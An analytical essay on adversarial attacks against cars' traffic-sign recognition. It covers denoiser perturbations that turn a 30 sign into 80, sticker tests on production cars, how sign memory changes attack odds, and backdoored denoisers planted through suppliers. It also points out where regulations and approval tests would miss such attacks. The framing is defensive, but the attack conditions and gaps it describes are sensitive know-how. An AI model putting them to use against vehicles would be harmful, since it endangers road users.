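Intelligent speed assistance determines the local speed limit, then warns drivers who exceed it or holds the car's speed down. The system can read signs with a camera, use map data, or combine the two. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires two different signals:

- a failure warning, which stays on while a fault keeps the system from working as required. The fault can be electrical, or something may be covering the camera. Temporary problems such as sun glare don't count.
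- a signal that no speed limit is available, for instance because the sign is missing, partly hidden, turned the wrong way or ambiguous. The car may show an assumed limit with a question mark beside it.

Mud on the camera turns on the failure warning, but low sun can temporarily blind the camera without triggering it. The regulation doesn't mention the sign recogniser's confidence, so a manufacturer could choose whether to use a confidence threshold to decide that no limit is available.

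The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires more of cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. It covers systems that steer and control speed within a lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The system must continuously check for faults, including the failure of a single sensor, and check its detection range, the distance at which its sensors can reliably recognise a target. The car may ask the driver to take over in bad weather, at roadworks or where lane markings are missing. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can mean coming to a stop.

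When a sharp frame contains a false sign, the sensors still work and the detection range is unchanged. If the car measured its range on denoised frames, this check might even miss poor visibility, because the frames would look clearer than the ones the camera recorded.

### A clean frame with the wrong sign

Suppose roadworks have lowered the limit on a street from 50 to 30 km/h, but the car's map still shows 50 and the driver is travelling at 50. An attack makes the denoiser turn the temporary 30 sign into a sharp image of an 80 sign.

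| Check | Could it reveal the false 80? |
|---|---|
| Covered or faulty camera | No, the camera works |
| No speed limit available | No, the car has read one |
| Recogniser's confidence | Only if its confidence in the 80 is low |
| Other frames of the same sign | Yes, if some of them still show 30 |
| Map | It disagrees with the 80, but it would also disagree with the true 30 |
| Radar or lidar | Probably not, since they measure distance and shape rather than printed numbers |
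| Readings shared by other cars | Yes, if those cars read 30 |
| Driver | Yes, if the driver sees both the sign and the car's reading |

The map would be more useful with a permanent sign, because if both showed 50, a camera reading of 80 would stand out. With temporary signs, the car has to use the camera's reading over the map's. The EU approval test enforces this by using signs whose positions are not in the car's map data. The car passes only if it displays the number on each sign within two seconds of passing it, or within ten metres at very low speeds. A manufacturer couldn't have the car use the lower of the two numbers, because the car would fail the test whenever the number on the sign was higher than the map's. In the example, that rule would also produce 50, which is still 20 too high.

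The European Commission calls a combination of camera, satellite positioning and digital map "the preferred option with the greatest reliability", but doesn't require it. In the United States, many cars may rely on the camera alone. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the official websites and owner's manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands there. They found that at least 13 brands used a windscreen camera to read signs, with no mention of any other source for 12 of them. Manuals leave out much of how the software works, so some of these cars may also use a map.

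Comparing frames is promising because the car sees each sign many times. The EU requirements apply to signs that are in clear view for at least one second, or about 20 frames at 20 frames per second. If an attack changed only a few of those frames, the car could use the speed limit it read in most of them. The regulation specifies how soon the car must have the right limit, but the manufacturer decides how many frames must agree.

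The driver is the most independent check, since they see the real sign through the windscreen. But if an attack makes the car read a 30 sign as 80, a driver doing 50 gets no warning that would make them look again. If the car had read the sign correctly, it would soon have warned them, in many cars with a sound or vibration after about three seconds. The car doesn't have to display the false 80 either, because the display is compulsory only when the car is going faster than the limit it has determined. An attack that turned an 80 into a 30 would be much easier to notice, because the car would warn the driver at a normal speed.

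Drivers may also be used to mistakes. In the EU road test, a car must identify the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance overall and 80% on each type of road, so it could be wrong for up to 40 kilometres of a 400-kilometre test drive and still pass. A driver who sees an odd limit on the display has little reason to suspect an attack.

The approval tests also don't show how often a car would catch an altered sign. They use signs without significant damage, and the regulation counts vandalism as damage. If the car responds to a very lifelike sign that doesn't apply to it, the testers may agree to leave that mistake out of the score. Both exceptions make sense in a test of ordinary driving, but they exclude the cases most relevant to attacks.

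### When there is no driver to object

Fully automated cars can't count on a driver to notice a false sign. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for these cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. The forum expects them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Manufacturers will have to show that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", monitor its performance continuously and store safety-relevant data. The rules don't cover driver assistance, which has its own regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024).

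GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment proposed that month on how manufacturers describe the system's response to failures. These responses include a fallback mode, redundancy (having a spare) and diversity (using systems that work differently). Diversity is the most useful of these against a false sign. Two cameras that feed the same denoiser might both show a 30 sign as 80, while a second system with a different denoiser, or none, might still read 30. A fallback mode starts only after the car has detected a failure, so it wouldn't start if the car accepted the 80 as correct.

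Stored data could help investigators afterwards if it includes the raw frames, because the denoised frames alone would show an 80.

### Stickers on real signs

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy, using four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They put stickers on road signs. The stickers' patterns were computed to hide the signs from the cars' software while leaving them visible to people. The researchers didn't alter the camera's frames or attack a denoiser, so the results are relevant to the cars' general defences but don't show whether MIGA would work.

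The researchers tested four of these five cars: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They did not say which four, to protect the manufacturers. Two of the cars tested could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs. The researchers reproduced three published attacks and computed each on two publicly available recognition models, giving six attacks for every sign. They tried each attack three times.

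| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Remembered the sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), while the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. Both hid the stop sign from the same car all three times. One used an attack whose original paper reported a success rate of only 18.9%. All the cars recognised the same signs without stickers every time.

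An attack that works half the time would fail all three attempts in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that work occasionally. Wang and colleagues also tested only on sunny afternoons, on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

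### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues found that some cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically drops the object within about three seconds once it is out of view.

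This makes hiding a sign harder. If the car recognises the sign even briefly on the way towards it, the attack has failed. Showing the car a sign that isn't there becomes easier, because one brief success is enough. Suppose an attack works with probability x in each of m stretches of road, and each stretch is long enough for the car to memorise a sign. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)^m

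If an attacker has an independent 50% chance of fooling the car in each of five stretches, the chance of hiding a sign in all five is about 3%, while the chance of making a false sign appear in at least one is about 97%.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this calculation to re-examine the three hiding attacks, this time on research models to which the attacker had full access. The attacks succeeded in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames on average. When the researchers included memory, the success rates fell to 7%, 45% and 5%. One of the original papers also proposed an attack that makes a false stop sign appear. On unfamiliar models, the researchers calculated a success rate of 64% for this attack with memory, compared with 12% for the hiding attack from the same paper. They did not test false signs on the four cars, so the 64% may not hold on the road.

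The formulas also assume that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. This is doubtful, because a sticker that suits a particular car's software may work all the way to the sign. In the tests with real cars, each attack worked either every time or never, which fits this explanation better than repeated luck. Memory also can't explain all of the failed attacks. C1 had no lasting memory and withstood all six attacks, while the only car that missed a sign had lasting memory.

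A third possibility, which Wang and colleagues discuss but didn't test, is an attack that changes one sign into another, like the 30 into an 80. The result depends on how the car handles a new reading that contradicts the one in its memory. If it keeps the old reading, the frames taken farthest from the sign determine which speed limit the car uses. An attacker could then make the car read 80 at a distance without altering the later frames, because the car would ignore the correct 30 as it came closer. If the car replaces the old reading with the new one, the last frames before the sign determine the limit.

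So memory could turn a short-lived error into a lasting one. If the car instead compared all its readings at the end and treated a mix of 30 and 80 as suspect, it would catch attacks that affect only some of the frames. But it would also flag signs that it misread at first because of ordinary blur or distance, and the study has no figures on how often that happens.

### Could an outsider reach the denoiser?

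An attack on a denoiser can affect a car only if the car has one, and MIGA was designed for learned denoisers. The EU regulation on speed assistance neither requires nor forbids them. Driving tests can't show whether a car uses one, because outsiders can't inspect the software. Wang and colleagues could only guess why two attacks worked and the others failed, and they couldn't have told whether a denoiser played a part. Approval authorities are in a better position to ask, since manufacturers must give them a description of the system's basic design.

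Even if a car uses a learned denoiser, MIGA would be hard to carry out in its published form. The attacker would need a copy of the denoiser, access to the frames before denoising, and a clean original of each frame, which doesn't exist for live video. At 20 frames a second, the attacker's software would also have only 50 milliseconds to compute each perturbation.

An attacker with that much control over a car has simpler options, such as pasting an 80 into the frame or changing the speed limit after the car has read the sign. Nobody in the car looks at the raw frames, so the attacker has little reason to keep the change faint unless the manufacturer has installed a detector to check them. An attacker without access to the electronics can put a sticker on the sign or set up a fake sign. Stickers usually failed in Wang and colleagues' tests, but they are cheap, and the attacker can keep trying.

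A sticker could in principle exploit the denoiser too. But unlike MIGA's perturbations, it would have to work from many distances and angles, with different random noise in every frame. It would work best at night, when frames are noisy and the denoiser removes the most noise. Wang and colleagues tested in bright sunshine, so their results give little indication of how cars would perform at night.

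The threat is more realistic if the attacker trains the attack into the denoiser before it goes into the car, as with the super-resolution models from Oak Ridge. The attacker would need access to a supplier or to the manufacturer's software, but not to any individual car, and every car that used the network would have the same fault. With a backdoor like the one by Jiang and colleagues, a sticker on a sign could be the trigger. Their triggers were in image files, so it is unclear whether a printed one would still work as distance and light change.

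Some existing rules make tampering harder. At approval, EU manufacturers must explain confidentially how they protect speed assistance against "simple unauthorised modification", or provide a second way to check that it works. Periodic inspections can also check that the software hasn't been altered, if the car's electronics allow it. These checks are aimed at changes made after approval. They wouldn't expose a denoiser that already contained the backdoor at approval, because the altered network would be part of the approved software.

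A digital perturbation from a passing stranger therefore seems unlikely, but a tampered network is possible, and manufacturers could test for one. They can run the denoiser on recorded drives and compare the signs in its output with the real signs along the route. This would expose a network that regularly changed signs, but it would miss a backdoor unless the trigger appeared in the recordings.
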